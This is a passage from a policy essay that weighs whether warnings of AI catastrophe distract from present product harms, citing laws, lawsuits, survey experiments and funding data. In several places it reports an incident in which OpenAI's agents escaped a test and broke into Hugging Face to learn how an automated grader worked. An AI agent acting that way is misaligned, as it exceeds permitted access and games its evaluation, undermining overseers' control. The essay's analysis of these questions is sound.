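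The Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer-protection agency, is also examining companion chatbots. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they test for and limit harm to children. The orders are part of a study and don't accuse anyone of breaking the law. The findings could lead to enforcement, but the study doesn't oblige any company to change its chatbot. The agency's earlier study of social media and video services took almost four years from orders to report.

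Binding law clearly covers product harms more than frontier risk. Besides SB 243, general laws on injury, deception, data and discrimination apply to product harms and make no exception for AI. The main laws specifically on frontier risk are SB 53 and a similar New York law due to take effect in January 2027, along with the EU's duties for makers of the most capable models, which companies can meet by following a code of practice. General laws cover some frontier risk too, since hacking and building biological weapons are already crimes, but they fit poorly when an AI agent breaks into a company without being told to.

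Both kinds of harm also have areas with very little law. An adult who slowly becomes dependent on a chatbot has few specific protections and would struggle to prove in court that the chatbot caused the problem. Experiments inside AI companies get little outside scrutiny, even though OpenAI's agents escaped during a test.

### Washington's attempt to override the states

Much of the American law described here comes from the states, and the federal government wants to override some of it. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for a federal law that would replace many of them but leave child-safety laws in place. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move to override state laws since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's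 *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The first big test was a 2024 Colorado law that requires companies to guard against discrimination when AI helps make important decisions, such as whom to hire. The state postponed the law, and a working group proposed a narrower approach. In April 2026 xAI sued to block the law, and two weeks later the Justice Department asked to join the case (Faegre Drinker, 2026).

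In June a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives published a draft bill that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that it would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. Consumer advocates and unions objected, and House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about advanced AI. The suspension would seem to threaten SB 53 more directly than SB 243, though that would depend largely on how courts interpret "development".

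Congress had not passed an override by early December. Democrats will control both chambers from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible. Laws protecting children look fairly safe under either party, but laws against algorithmic discrimination look much more vulnerable.

### Laws, enforcement and prevention

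Premise 4 is true if it means only that laws against product harms exist. Showing that outsiders can leave these harms to the legal system also requires evidence that authorities enforce the laws and that enforcement prevents harm. The Grok case is strong evidence against both. The EU had a preventive law, X filed its reports, and the images spread anyway. Almost a year later, neither the Commission nor Ofcom had reached a final decision.

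Lawsuits have done better, though mostly through the threat of liability and bad publicity. OpenAI and Character.AI both changed their products before any jury had ruled against them. But the threat works only if enough victims can use it. Suppose a design flaw will do $100 million of harm and would cost $30 million to fix. The company would save money by fixing it if every victim sued and won full damages, but if victims recovered only a tenth of the damage, it would expect to pay $10 million and would save money by leaving the flaw in place. The threat is probably strongest after a death, when a family may search the chat records, and weakest for emotional dependence or a biased score.

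People who want to put catastrophic risk first can accept all of this and reply that even slow, patchy regulation is more than catastrophic risk gets. That is correct as a comparison of legal coverage. Victims of product harms can also sue afterwards, while a law meant to prevent extinction has to work the first time. This is a good reason to support laws like SB 53.

However, the amount of law is a poor guide to how much an extra dollar would achieve. Tech Justice Law, one of the groups representing the families, had filed a dozen suits against OpenAI in California with its partners before adding four more in October, according to Bernard and Hendrix. If all 16 are among the 33 coordinated cases, they make up almost half of the total. When so much of the enforcement depends on one advocacy group and its partners, a donor could probably still make a large difference by funding more of it.

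## What the distraction critique claims

Critics who call concern about catastrophic AI risk a distraction believe it is part of the reason some product harms get too little money or legal attention, though this neglect may have other causes. They use "distraction" for at least five different claims, and proving one would not necessarily prove the others.

| Claim | What would support it | What would not be enough |
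|---|---|---|
| Talk of catastrophe uses up public attention | People who hear it care less about present harms than similar people who don't | Many headlines about extinction |
| It takes money and talent | Donors or researchers who would otherwise have chosen present harms chose catastrophic risk instead | Rapid growth in AI safety funding |
| It steers lawmakers | Bills on present harms stalled or became weaker because legislators had turned to catastrophe | Speeches about superintelligence |
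| It decides who counts as an expert | Committees and journalists stopped consulting people who study or suffer present harms | Executives often appearing on television |
| Companies use it on purpose to avoid accountability | Internal documents or testimony that describe such a plan | Companies benefiting from the talk |

Only the last claim concerns motive. The others could be true even if everyone who warns of catastrophe means every word of it.

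### Attention, money and law

The most careful case that attention is limited is *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, which Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues published in the magazine *Noema* soon after the extinction statement of May 2023. They argue that people take cues from each other about what to worry about, so public discussion gathers around a few subjects. Institutions have limits too, since "Governments only pass a certain number of laws each year". They would let research on existential risk continue, but they don't want governments to treat it as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They fear that surveillance, disinformation and biased systems would then get less attention.

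They add that although prioritising existential risk may make known harms harder to deal with, "The converse is not true." Limited attention alone can't explain this asymmetry, because an hour a committee spends on biased hiring software is also an hour not spent on superintelligence. They argue partly that work on present harms helps with both problems. For example, people who have learned to recognise manipulation by today's chatbots would be harder for a future system to manipulate. But they grant that some research on existential risk has immediate benefits, such as better ways to detect manipulation. If each kind of work helps the other, the asymmetry depends mostly on their belief that extinction is extremely unlikely.

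Other critics write as if catastrophic risk had already taken up all the available attention. University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* relays academic ethicists' complaint that industry leaders are "monopolizing global discourse" about AI. Yet alarm about catastrophe can also create an audience for its critics. Within about ten days of Coxon's resignation in September 2026, Lennard wrote in *The Intercept* about opposition to data centres, and Ball (2026) called for urgent laws on fraud, deepfakes and AI-generated child abuse images in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. They might have had less space in a quieter month. To find out whether attention to one danger reduces concern about another, researchers have to compare people who have and haven't heard the warnings. Hoes and Gilardi (2025)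 did this in three survey experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

In an extract from her book *Unmasking AI*, which appears in AIPressRoom's *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, Joy Buolamwini writes that calling hypothetical existential harms more important "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Her examples of existing harms are people who lose hospital care, a loan or a home because of an AI system's decision, and she says that "AI systems can kill us slowly". She isn't against preventing deadly AI, and she supports a ban on autonomous weapons. She objects to people playing down present harms by ranking them lower, and the neglectedness argument ranks them lower.

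In September 2025, AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, published Müller and Spielkamp's position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, which says that longtermists and effective altruists "receive outsized resources" (AlgorithmWatch, 2025). But a large share for one cause doesn't show that another has lost anything. Suppose donors gave work on present harms $50 million and AI safety $10 million in one year, then $60 million and $100 million a few years later. Work on present harms would have fallen from 83% to 38% of the total, although its funding had risen by a fifth. It would have lost $20 million if donors would otherwise have given it $80 million, but gained $10 million if they would otherwise have given it $50 million.

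In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at Gebru's institute, accuse corporate labs of publishing pseudoscientific reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Two years later, in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, an episode of their podcast, Bender and Hanna (2026) criticised a panel Senator Sanders had hosted on the existential threat of AI. In July, The Nation (2026) complained that he had begun repeating the fears of Anthropic's chief executive. Sanders does talk about extinction more than these critics would like. To show that this has left anyone less protected, they would need to name a bill on present harms that he dropped or neglected.

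Müller and Spielkamp describe how funders can reach lawmakers through fellowships. In 2022 a fellowship programme run by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The placement gave the funder a way to bring its ideas into an important office, but it isn't evidence that Heinrich did less about discrimination or deepfakes as a result.

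Rules against catastrophe could also interfere with other rules, even if legislators had enough time for both. Richards and colleagues give the example of limits on publishing AI models openly. Such limits make sense if the aim is to stop a dangerous system from spreading, but they could also make models harder for outsiders to inspect and help a few large companies keep their lead. This seems the most convincing version of the claim about lawmakers because it identifies a specific conflict that a legislature would have to settle.

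### Who gets to be an expert

*Nature*'s editors made a different complaint in a June 2023 editorial, in a passage reproduced in AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. They wrote that doomsday talk "allows a homogeneous group of company executives and technologists to dominate the conversation", and quoted Amba Kak, the AI Now Institute's director, as saying that industry leaders' open letters were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert". The editors wanted future consultations to include researchers who study AI's harms and people from communities at particular risk. Marginal Revolution's *Nature on AGI risk* (2023) quotes this demand and calls it "lameness".

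In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), Gebru, Bender and colleagues, who wrote the 2021 paper "Stochastic Parrots" on the dangers of large language models, responded to the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause. They agreed with the letter that unelected tech leaders shouldn't make the big decisions about AI, but they didn't want academics to make them either, since many academics depend on Silicon Valley's money. They wanted a say for migrants at automated borders, artists whose work companies have taken, and workers traumatised by filtering what AI systems produce.

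This complaint can be right even when present harms get plenty of coverage. For example, a hearing on biased hiring software would address a present harm, but if only the companies selling the software testified, it would still leave out the applicants the software rejects. The complaint also doesn't depend on how likely a catastrophe is. If AI might kill everyone, its makers are not the only people with a stake in what to do about it.

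News coverage in 2026 somewhat supported the critics. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball describes an interview with Geoffrey Hinton on the BBC's *Newsnight*. Hinton called Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction "not unreasonable", and the presenter answered "Wow. Oh my god." She could have asked how Hubinger had arrived at the number. Ball thinks journalists assume that the people who make a technology know best where it will lead, although building a language model requires no special knowledge of how societies respond to danger.

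But Hanna and Bender would also exclude some research. They urge policymakers to rely on peer-reviewed scholarship, and dismiss much of the work from corporate labs and the academics those labs fund as "junk science". Some of that criticism is fair, since outsiders can't check a claim about a model whose training data is secret. However, a regulator who ignored company research would know very little about the most capable systems. Worry about catastrophe also doesn't always exclude other experts, as the mixed authorship of the *International AI Safety Report* shows.

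### Avoiding accountability, with or without a plan

Some critics accuse the industry of a deliberate trick. In a line that Price quotes, *Nature*'s editors wrote of "a magician’s sleight of hand". Hanna and Bender warned regulators not to "fall for this maneuver", but they cite no document or witness to show that anyone planned it.

Other critics focus on the effects of talk about existential risk rather than the motives behind it, which gives them less to prove. Lennard writes that such talk is convenient regardless of "what these CEOs and their employees actually believe". Ball thinks Coxon and Hubinger spoke in good faith, but cites a suggestion by Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, that such claims may create a smokescreen "whether intentionally or not". Richards and colleagues also believe that most researchers who raise the alarm are sincere.

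Lennard finds the timing suspicious because the chief executives called for a slowdown just when opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. But their call also came within days of Coxon's resignation and weeks after investigators described how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Either event could explain the timing without any plan to change the subject.

The wording of reports can also shift blame. After the attack, many reports said that the AI had "gone rogue". Ball objects that this makes the system sound like a criminal and leaves out the company. Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball cites, points out that OpenAI had switched off safeguards against hacking and accidentally left the agents a route to the internet. Gebru and colleagues had made the general point three years earlier: "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." They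 are right about who is responsible. Researchers could test whether readers blame a company less when a report says its AI went rogue. Eight states sued OpenAI partly over the breach despite such reports.

Müller and Spielkamp think existential risk suits companies because it costs them nothing now. They argue that if AI stays under control, profits are safe, and if it doesn't, nobody will be left to care about profits. This argument was more persuasive in 2025 than it is now. Since the breach, OpenAI has been paying for extra monitoring, and the Sanders and Casar bill would stop several companies from building what they are aiming for. If the companies talked about extinction to keep regulators away, it has not worked very well.

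### A formal version of the argument

Swoboda and colleagues turned the critique found in newspapers and blogs into a formal argument. The first premise is that talk about existential risk has four particular effects. The second is that if the talk has those effects, it distracts from the real harms AI does today. They then ask whether each effect occurs, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

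| Alleged effect | Does it occur? | Did the talk cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment in AI | Yes; funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion | No evidence; ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily; the money could support work on both kinds of risk |
| Tech executives dominate policy debate and argue for self-regulation | Partly; academics, politicians and others are prominent too | Probably not; executives already had money and power | It could, but fear of catastrophe also strengthens the case for regulation |
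| Companies steer debate towards future risks | Little evidence | Companies seem to use other methods, such as contracts that silence staff | To some extent, if they play down present harms |
| Politicians concentrate on laws for future AI | Mostly not; California passed laws on deepfakes | No; California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk | In principle |

They also doubt the second premise, because one problem can gain attention and resources without another losing them. They conclude that the claims are "largely unsupported".

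That is fair to the evidence the critics had offered, and since they made the causal claim, they should be the ones to support it. But a lack of evidence for a cause doesn't show that there is none, and Swoboda and colleagues sometimes write as if it did. ChatGPT surely explains much of the rise in investment, but it needn't explain all of it. Funding grew by about $22 billion, so even a tenth of the growth would be more than $2 billion, and nobody has measured how much of it came from excitement about world-ending machines. Swoboda and colleagues also point out that attention to present harms has held steady or grown. But attention, like funding, can grow and still be smaller than it would have been without the talk of extinction.

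A few of their examples are weak. They note that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased pictures from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable" in 2024. This shows that Google responds to embarrassment, but it doesn't show what its lobbyists talk about. Their California example is also out of date, since the governor who vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk in 2024 signed another, SB 53, a year later. But SB 53 and the chatbot law, SB 243, support their broader point, because the same legislature dealt with both catastrophic risks and current harms.

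The reconstruction also makes the critics' argument depend on all four effects by listing them in a single premise, although a critic would need only one of them to be real and harmful. It also leaves out the claim that donors and researchers have moved from present harms to AI safety, since the investment in the first premise is investment in AI itself. Someone who accepted every answer in the table could therefore still believe Buolamwini about the flow of resources.

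Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter that Gebru and colleagues attacked. The paper lists this affiliation, which gives readers a reason to check the reasoning with extra care, but they can find its errors without knowing who employs Uuk.

### When the critique depends on the odds

Researchers can find out whether warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from present harms without knowing how likely a catastrophe is, but they need that probability to judge whether the trade is a bad one. Most people would accept a good deal of distraction if the probability were Hubinger's 10%, but almost none if it were one in a billion. A critic who says the risk is too unlikely to deserve attention therefore first has to show that the probability is that low.

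Richards and colleagues argue partly by comparing concern about extinction to Pascal's wager. In the version they criticise, hell is infinitely bad, so believing in God is the safer bet however unlikely God may be. Similarly, if extinction were infinitely bad, any probability above zero would make it the top priority, and no evidence could change that. This is a good objection to anyone who treats extinction as infinitely bad. But the present-generation version of the neglectedness argument counts eight billion lives, a finite number, so it would fail if the probability turned out to be low enough. Price adds that the worry about tiny probabilities hardly applies to AI, because experts' estimates are not tiny.

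Critics also point out that the world spends little on preventing a large asteroid strike, which could wipe out humanity, because one is so unlikely. But astronomers can base their estimates on orbits and craters. Nobody has a comparable record for superintelligent machines, so the low priority given to asteroids is a poor guide to the right priority for AI.

Some critics have a more basic reason for thinking the danger remote. They think language models are the wrong kind of thing to be dangerous. Hanna and Bender wrote that such models have no understanding and cannot reason. Richard Seymour, a socialist author, argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that a model has no more internal goals than a thermostat. On this view, people who warn of takeover first use "goal" as shorthand for a pattern in the model's output, then treat it as something that can cause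 new behaviour. This ambiguity is real, but a system can affect the world without internal goals, as a thermostat does when it turns on the heating. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to find out how an automated grader worked, and the company had to deal with the same damage whether or not the agents understood anything.

Müller and Spielkamp say that nobody knows the probability, not that it is low. They point out that the numbers in circulation are experts' opinions rather than frequencies like those of coin tosses. Ball has the same complaint about Hubinger's 10%. Price replies that people who manage risks often have to work with rough judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. Both points seem right. A guess of 10% shouldn't be treated as a measurement, but the lack of a measurement is no reason to assume the probability is zero.

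Müller and Spielkamp also reject the calculation. They argue that if every future generation counts, a small cut in extinction risk outweighs anything that happens to people now, including violations of their rights, so "one framework is designed to override the other". This objection applies to strong longtermism but has much less force against Nanda's argument, which doesn't depend on future generations.

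Price argues that the burden of proof should fall on those who dismiss the danger. Emergency departments examine many healthy people with chest pain, because sending home one person with a heart attack is a much worse mistake. Price suggests commercial aviation as a rough standard for AI. About 100,000 flights take off each day and perhaps three a year have a serious accident, or roughly one in ten million. Superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 is 38,000 times higher, but this compares the risk of a single flight with the risk over 78 years. Spread evenly over those years, 0.38% is about one in 7.5 million per day, close to the risk of taking a flight every day. Price could answer that a plane crash kills a few hundred people and extinction would kill billions, so the limit for AI should be far stricter.

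In the emergency department example, patients with broken arms wait longer if doctors examine everyone with chest pain. Critics worry that work on AI catastrophe similarly takes attention from other problems. Price's principle is a good reason for someone to work on AI catastrophe, and Richards and colleagues accept that some research on unlikely extinction scenarios is worthwhile. But the principle doesn't determine how many people should do this work instead of addressing other problems.

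In *Nature and the Machines*, an earlier version of the essay, Price and Connelly (2023) accused the critics of assuming "absurdly" that people can't worry about two things at once. Individuals and societies can, but a committee with time for only one hearing has to choose. Price and Connelly are more persuasive when they describe how the dangers connect. They say that if addictive apps worsen a mental health crisis, society will find it harder to handle every other threat. Müller and Spielkamp suggest a similar chain, in which human rights violations weaken democracy and a weakened democracy can't cooperate to prevent a catastrophe, but they admit that they have no measurements to support it.

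### Judging a warning by who gives it

The Conversation's *No, AI probably won't kill us all* makes a simple version of the argument from motive. It says that many of the prominent people calling for regulation have ties to established AI companies, that "there is money and power at stake", and that fear presents an opportunity. Seymour explains that fear is an opportunity because a machine powerful enough to destroy humanity also sounds worth a large share of society's money. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it.

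A speaker's interest in giving a warning does not show that the warning is false, but it is a reason to look for other sources. Suppose someone thinks an AI disaster has a 2% chance of happening, and a chief executive then warns of one. If the executive would have said the same thing whether or not the danger was real, the warning is not evidence either way, and the estimate should stay at 2%. If an independent scientist then gives the same warning, and is ten times as likely to do so when the danger is real as when it is not, the estimate should rise to about 17%.

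Seymour seems to have recognized this difficulty. Phillips reports that Seymour had called AI risk "100 percent bullshit" and a "PR game" on X. In the *Jacobin* essay, though, Seymour says that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say, and spends much of the argument on whether AI systems can have goals. That is the better question to argue about, because it concerns the risk itself.

Price uses the space shuttle *Challenger* disaster to warn against attacking the messenger. In January 1986, the day before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied seals for the rockets, told NASA that it was too cold to fly. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by the advice, Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers, and seven astronauts died. Price concludes that well-run institutions filter out attacks on a whistleblower's character unless they bear on whether the advice is credible. The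 comparison fits Coxon better than it fits the chief executives. NASA and Thiokol's managers wanted to launch, so they had an interest in dismissing the danger, whereas the critics believe that AI companies profit from advertising the dangers of AI.

Phillips answers the charge of criti-hype by pointing out that the fable of the boy who cried wolf has a real wolf in it. Phillips admits that people have heard many false alarms, including Y2K, runaway nanotechnology and black holes from a particle collider. (Y2K is an odd example, because programmers spent years fixing the faulty dates.) But a plausible story about why someone might exaggerate can't replace looking at the evidence. Phillips also cites a warning from outside the industry by Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, that AI could threaten the systems banks rely on. Such a failure would be a catastrophe rather than an extinction,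 so the warning supports concern about frontier risk in general. Phillips likewise argues that AI could be far more dangerous than the critics allow even if it never threatens to kill everyone.

Critics also argue that industry leaders' conduct casts doubt on the sincerity of their warnings. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) asks why leaders who signed the extinction statement didn't shut down their data centres if they believed it. Buolamwini says companies could prove their sincerity by not releasing the tools they claim to fear. The challenge is reasonable, and the usual answer, that someone worse would build the technology first, is very convenient for the person giving it. But people can believe that answer and act on it, so their conduct doesn't prove they are lying. The challenge has no force against Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely,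 or against Coxon.

Interests can also lead people to dismiss the danger. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the *Noema* essay, is a vice president at Google. Richards and colleagues ask whether anyone wants governments to control advanced AI research as tightly as they control nuclear weapons research, and Google would have a great deal to lose from such controls. His position at Google doesn't refute the essay, just as Amodei's stake in Anthropic doesn't refute the extinction statement.

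## Evidence on whether talk of catastrophe diverts attention, money or law

Whether warnings of an AI catastrophe take attention, money and legislators' time from present harms is an empirical question that doesn't depend on the motives behind the warnings. The evidence is best on attention, which researchers can study in experiments. For money and law, researchers mainly look at what donors and governments have done since 2023 and consider what besides the warnings might explain it.

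### Three experiments on public attention

In 2024 Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction hypothesis in three online experiments with 10,800 people. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. A second group read about present dangers such as bias and misinformation, a third read about the benefits of AI, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

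Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. In Study 1, in February, 3,000 Americans rated how capable AI was of causing each. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so for Study 2, in May, they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons separately about impact and about likelihood over the next ten years. For Study 3, in June, they asked 4,800 Americans all three questions. They registered their 69 hypotheses in advance, so they could not pick a convenient test after seeing the results.

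The table shows how reading about existential risk changed people's ratings.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
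| AI's capability to cause present harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause present harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of present harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

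Researchers usually take an effect seriously when its P value is below 0.05. The adjustment makes that threshold harder to meet, because anyone who tests dozens of hypotheses will get a few striking results by luck.

If warnings of extinction distracted people from present harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. Six of the seven ratings rose, and the only change that passed the threshold was an increase. The headlines did work as warnings, since they raised people's estimates of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe. But people in every group still thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than an existential catastrophe, and more likely to do so.

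The exception is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which only just missed the threshold. If real, it would matter, because it is about 5% of the length of the scale, not much smaller than the 6–7% by which the headlines raised concern about existential harm on the shorter scale in Studies 1 and 3. Study 3 found no clear fall. Its unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a true effect between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4, which makes a fall of 0.42 unlikely, at least among Americans. However, the two studies did not measure quite the same thing, because half of the participants in Study 2 were British, and participants in Study 2 each rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while those in Study 3 rated them all.

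The impact ratings should also be treated with caution because participants rated existential risks and present harms as having about the same impact if they occurred. Someone who had taken human extinction literally would surely have rated its impact much higher than that of biased software. Many participants may have answered this question without much thought, and it is the only one whose results gave the critics any support.

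The experiments also have bigger limits. Participants saw five headlines once and gave their ratings in the same survey. People who hear about extinction every week for a year might react differently. Participants also didn't have to choose between the dangers, since they could give both an eight. Hoes and Gilardi asked people in the first two studies to rank the outcomes, which is closer to a choice, but their article relies on the ratings.

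The control group read nothing, so the experiments compared hearing about extinction with hearing nothing new. In a newspaper, an article about extinction may take the space of an article about hiring software. Readers would then care as much about biased hiring when they heard about it, but they would hear about it less often. Critics who complain about headlines mostly mean this kind of distraction, which the experiments were not designed to detect.

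Finally, the participants were members of the public, not legislators or donors. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) treats the experiments as evidence that individuals are not distracted, but leaves the question open for institutions. This reading seems right. Hoes's summary was more modest than the article's title. She said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". No independent team seems to have repeated the work, though the same team designed Study 3 partly to replicate the first two.

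### Searches, followers and a comparison with climate change

Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance, looked for evidence outside the laboratory in late 2023. GPT-4, the pause letter and the extinction statement had put catastrophic AI risk in the news that spring, so he asked how attention and support for addressing present harms had changed since then. He examined new policies, Google searches, Twitter followers, grants and the history of environmentalism. He disclosed that he was closer to the AI safety camp than to the AI ethics camp.

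The search data needed the most work. Interest in AI of every kind rose in 2023, so searches for both extinction and Emily Bender could have gone up together even if neither affected the other. Grunewald tried to remove this common cause. In effect, he fitted

interest in a present harm = a × interest in existential risk + b × interest in AI + everything else

to searches from January 2022 onwards. He did the same for people and organisations that work on present harms. The number a is the effect of existential risk, measured in standard deviations. If a is negative, then for a given level of interest in AI, people searched less for the present harm when they were searching more for existential risk.

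For most topics, a was too close to zero to distinguish from no effect. It was +0.4 for Bender (with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2 to 0.6) and +0.3 for Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League. It was −0.3 for copyright, which Grunewald named as the only topic that may have suffered, though his figures also show a small fall for the phrase "AI ethics", with an interval from −0.24 to −0.02. Neither fall is very worrying, because searches for both topics were higher after the spring of 2023 than before it, and most people who look up copyright are not thinking about AI.

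The model measures cause and effect only under the strong assumption that "everything else" is unrelated to interest in existential risk. A televised debate between Bender and Geoffrey Hinton, for example, would raise searches for both sides, and the model would wrongly attribute Bender's popularity to interest in existential risk. Grunewald admitted that the model was inaccurate and the evidence weak. As a check, he tested whether interest in existential risk raised searches for people who warn about it. It did for Nick Bostrom and three others, but not for Paul Christiano.

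Twitter follower counts suggest the same thing, since Bender, Arvind Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker, another prominent critic, all gained followers faster during or just after the weeks when extinction was in the news. One likely reason is that journalists wanted someone to respond to the extinction statement. But critics can become famous for calling extinction a distraction without the public learning more about problems such as biased medical software. Follower counts are also less useful now because many academics have left Twitter.

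Grunewald's last comparison was with climate change. He doubted that the complaint about AI must be mistaken just because, as people sometimes say, nobody accuses climate campaigners of distracting from air pollution or bird deaths. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of all deaths, often comes from the same sources as greenhouse gases, and arguably deserved more of the attention that went to the climate. But Santosh Harish, an expert on air quality, has said that rich countries began to care about the climate after they had controlled their air pollution. Grunewald concluded that one cause sometimes crowds out another, and that whether it does can be judged only from the details of each case.

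He also came to think that the question mattered less than the size of the risks, because people who agreed on the risks would stop arguing about distraction. This is slightly overstated, since two donors who both put the chance of extinction at 5% would still want to know whether a campaign about it would take anything away from other causes.

### Money for work on present harms

Grunewald's grant figures covered only a few organisations, but they showed no sign that funding had fallen. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave another $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Its support for Timnit Gebru's institute, DAIR, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. Grunewald warned that foundations take months to arrange a grant, so some of these decisions may date from before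 the extinction statement.

On 1 November 2023, ten American foundations announced a much larger sum, more than $200 million, for work on AI in the public interest, including protection from its harms. It is unclear how much of this was new, because the White House described the money as a commitment, while the MacArthur Foundation said the foundations were "already investing" it. The foundations did not say what period the total covered, so it cannot be converted to a yearly figure.

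In October 2025, ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, launched Humanity AI, which the MacArthur Foundation describes as a five-year, $500 million initiative. That averages $100 million a year. The initiative's five subjects are democracy, education, culture, work and security, and "security" includes driverless cars and automated decisions about loans.

The money has been slow to appear. Most of it will go through the foundations' own programmes, whose spending is hard to add up, but some will go through a shared fund. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists the fund's first awards, worth $8 million. DAIR and the AI Now Institute received $500,000 each, and $3 million went to a project that will host discussions of AI in libraries. The other $10 million in the title was for a later round, which Humanity AI (2026) opened to applicants in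 September.

Not all of the $500 million is for harm from today's products, and counting it all as money for victims would greatly overstate their share. The MacArthur Foundation made $10 million of its own grants in support of the initiative, including $2 million for AI Now's work on national security and $1 million for New America, a think tank, mainly for international dialogues on AI.

Funding for frontier risk grew much faster. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and expects to commit $1 billion or more in 2026. The funder committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, as much as Humanity AI would spend in three and a half years at its average rate. Its $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment organisation, was 20 times the size of the shared fund's first round.

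Present harms therefore receive a shrinking share of a growing total, but most of the frontier money would probably not have gone to them otherwise. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* (Campos and Schiff) traces the field's early funding to a small group of private donors, including the investor Peter Thiel, and its later growth to effective altruism. These funders were never likely to support DAIR. If Coefficient Giving had no interest in AI catastrophe, it would probably spend more on global health and farm animals, and it is increasing its giving to both this year anyway.

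At least one grant fits the critics' account. The Packard Foundation, a founder of Humanity AI, also funds a series of meetings at which leading scientists discuss AI risks. The foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records $300,000 for the meetings in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. The 2026 grant came from the foundation's budget for "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance", where a group working on discrimination might well have applied. But $150,000 is tiny compared with the $100 million a year that Humanity AI has promised.

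Funding for work on catastrophic risk could also draw researchers away from work on present harms. Coefficient Giving encourages the organisations it funds to offer higher salaries to compete for talent. DAIR, which started with $3.7 million from five foundations according to the Arizona Daily Star, cannot easily match the pay at an organisation like Redwood Research, which expects more than $70 million from Coefficient Giving over two years. That difference could influence a young researcher who is able to work on either fairness or loss of control. Tracking individual researchers' papers over several years would show how many have switched, and would test the critics' claim about talent better than comparing budgets.

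### What governments did

Four official decisions made between 2023 and 2025 can be used to test the claim about lawmakers. The claim holds for a decision if present harms received lower priority and if, as Swoboda and colleagues require, talk of catastrophe was the cause.

On 30 October 2023, five months after the extinction statement, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their safety tests. It also dealt with discrimination, fraud, privacy and job losses. Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Grunewald found that critics from AI ethics mostly complained that the order would be hard to enforce or didn't cover data enough, not that it neglected present harms. This is decent evidence against the distraction critique, although Campos and Schiff note that government documents on AI almost always include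 a large section on ethics. Officials may have included one partly out of habit.

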